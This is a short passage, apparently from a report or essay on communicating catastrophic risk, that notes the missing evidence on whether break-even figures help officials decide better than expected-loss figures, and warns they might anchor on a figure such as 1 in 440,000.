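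There is much less evidence on whether these formats work for catastrophes, since none of the experiments used a tiny chance of everyone dying. Nobody has shown that a break-even figure leads officials to better decisions than an expected loss does, or that advisers would keep it in a briefing. Officials might even anchor on the break-even figure and later remember 1 in 440,000 as an estimate of the danger.
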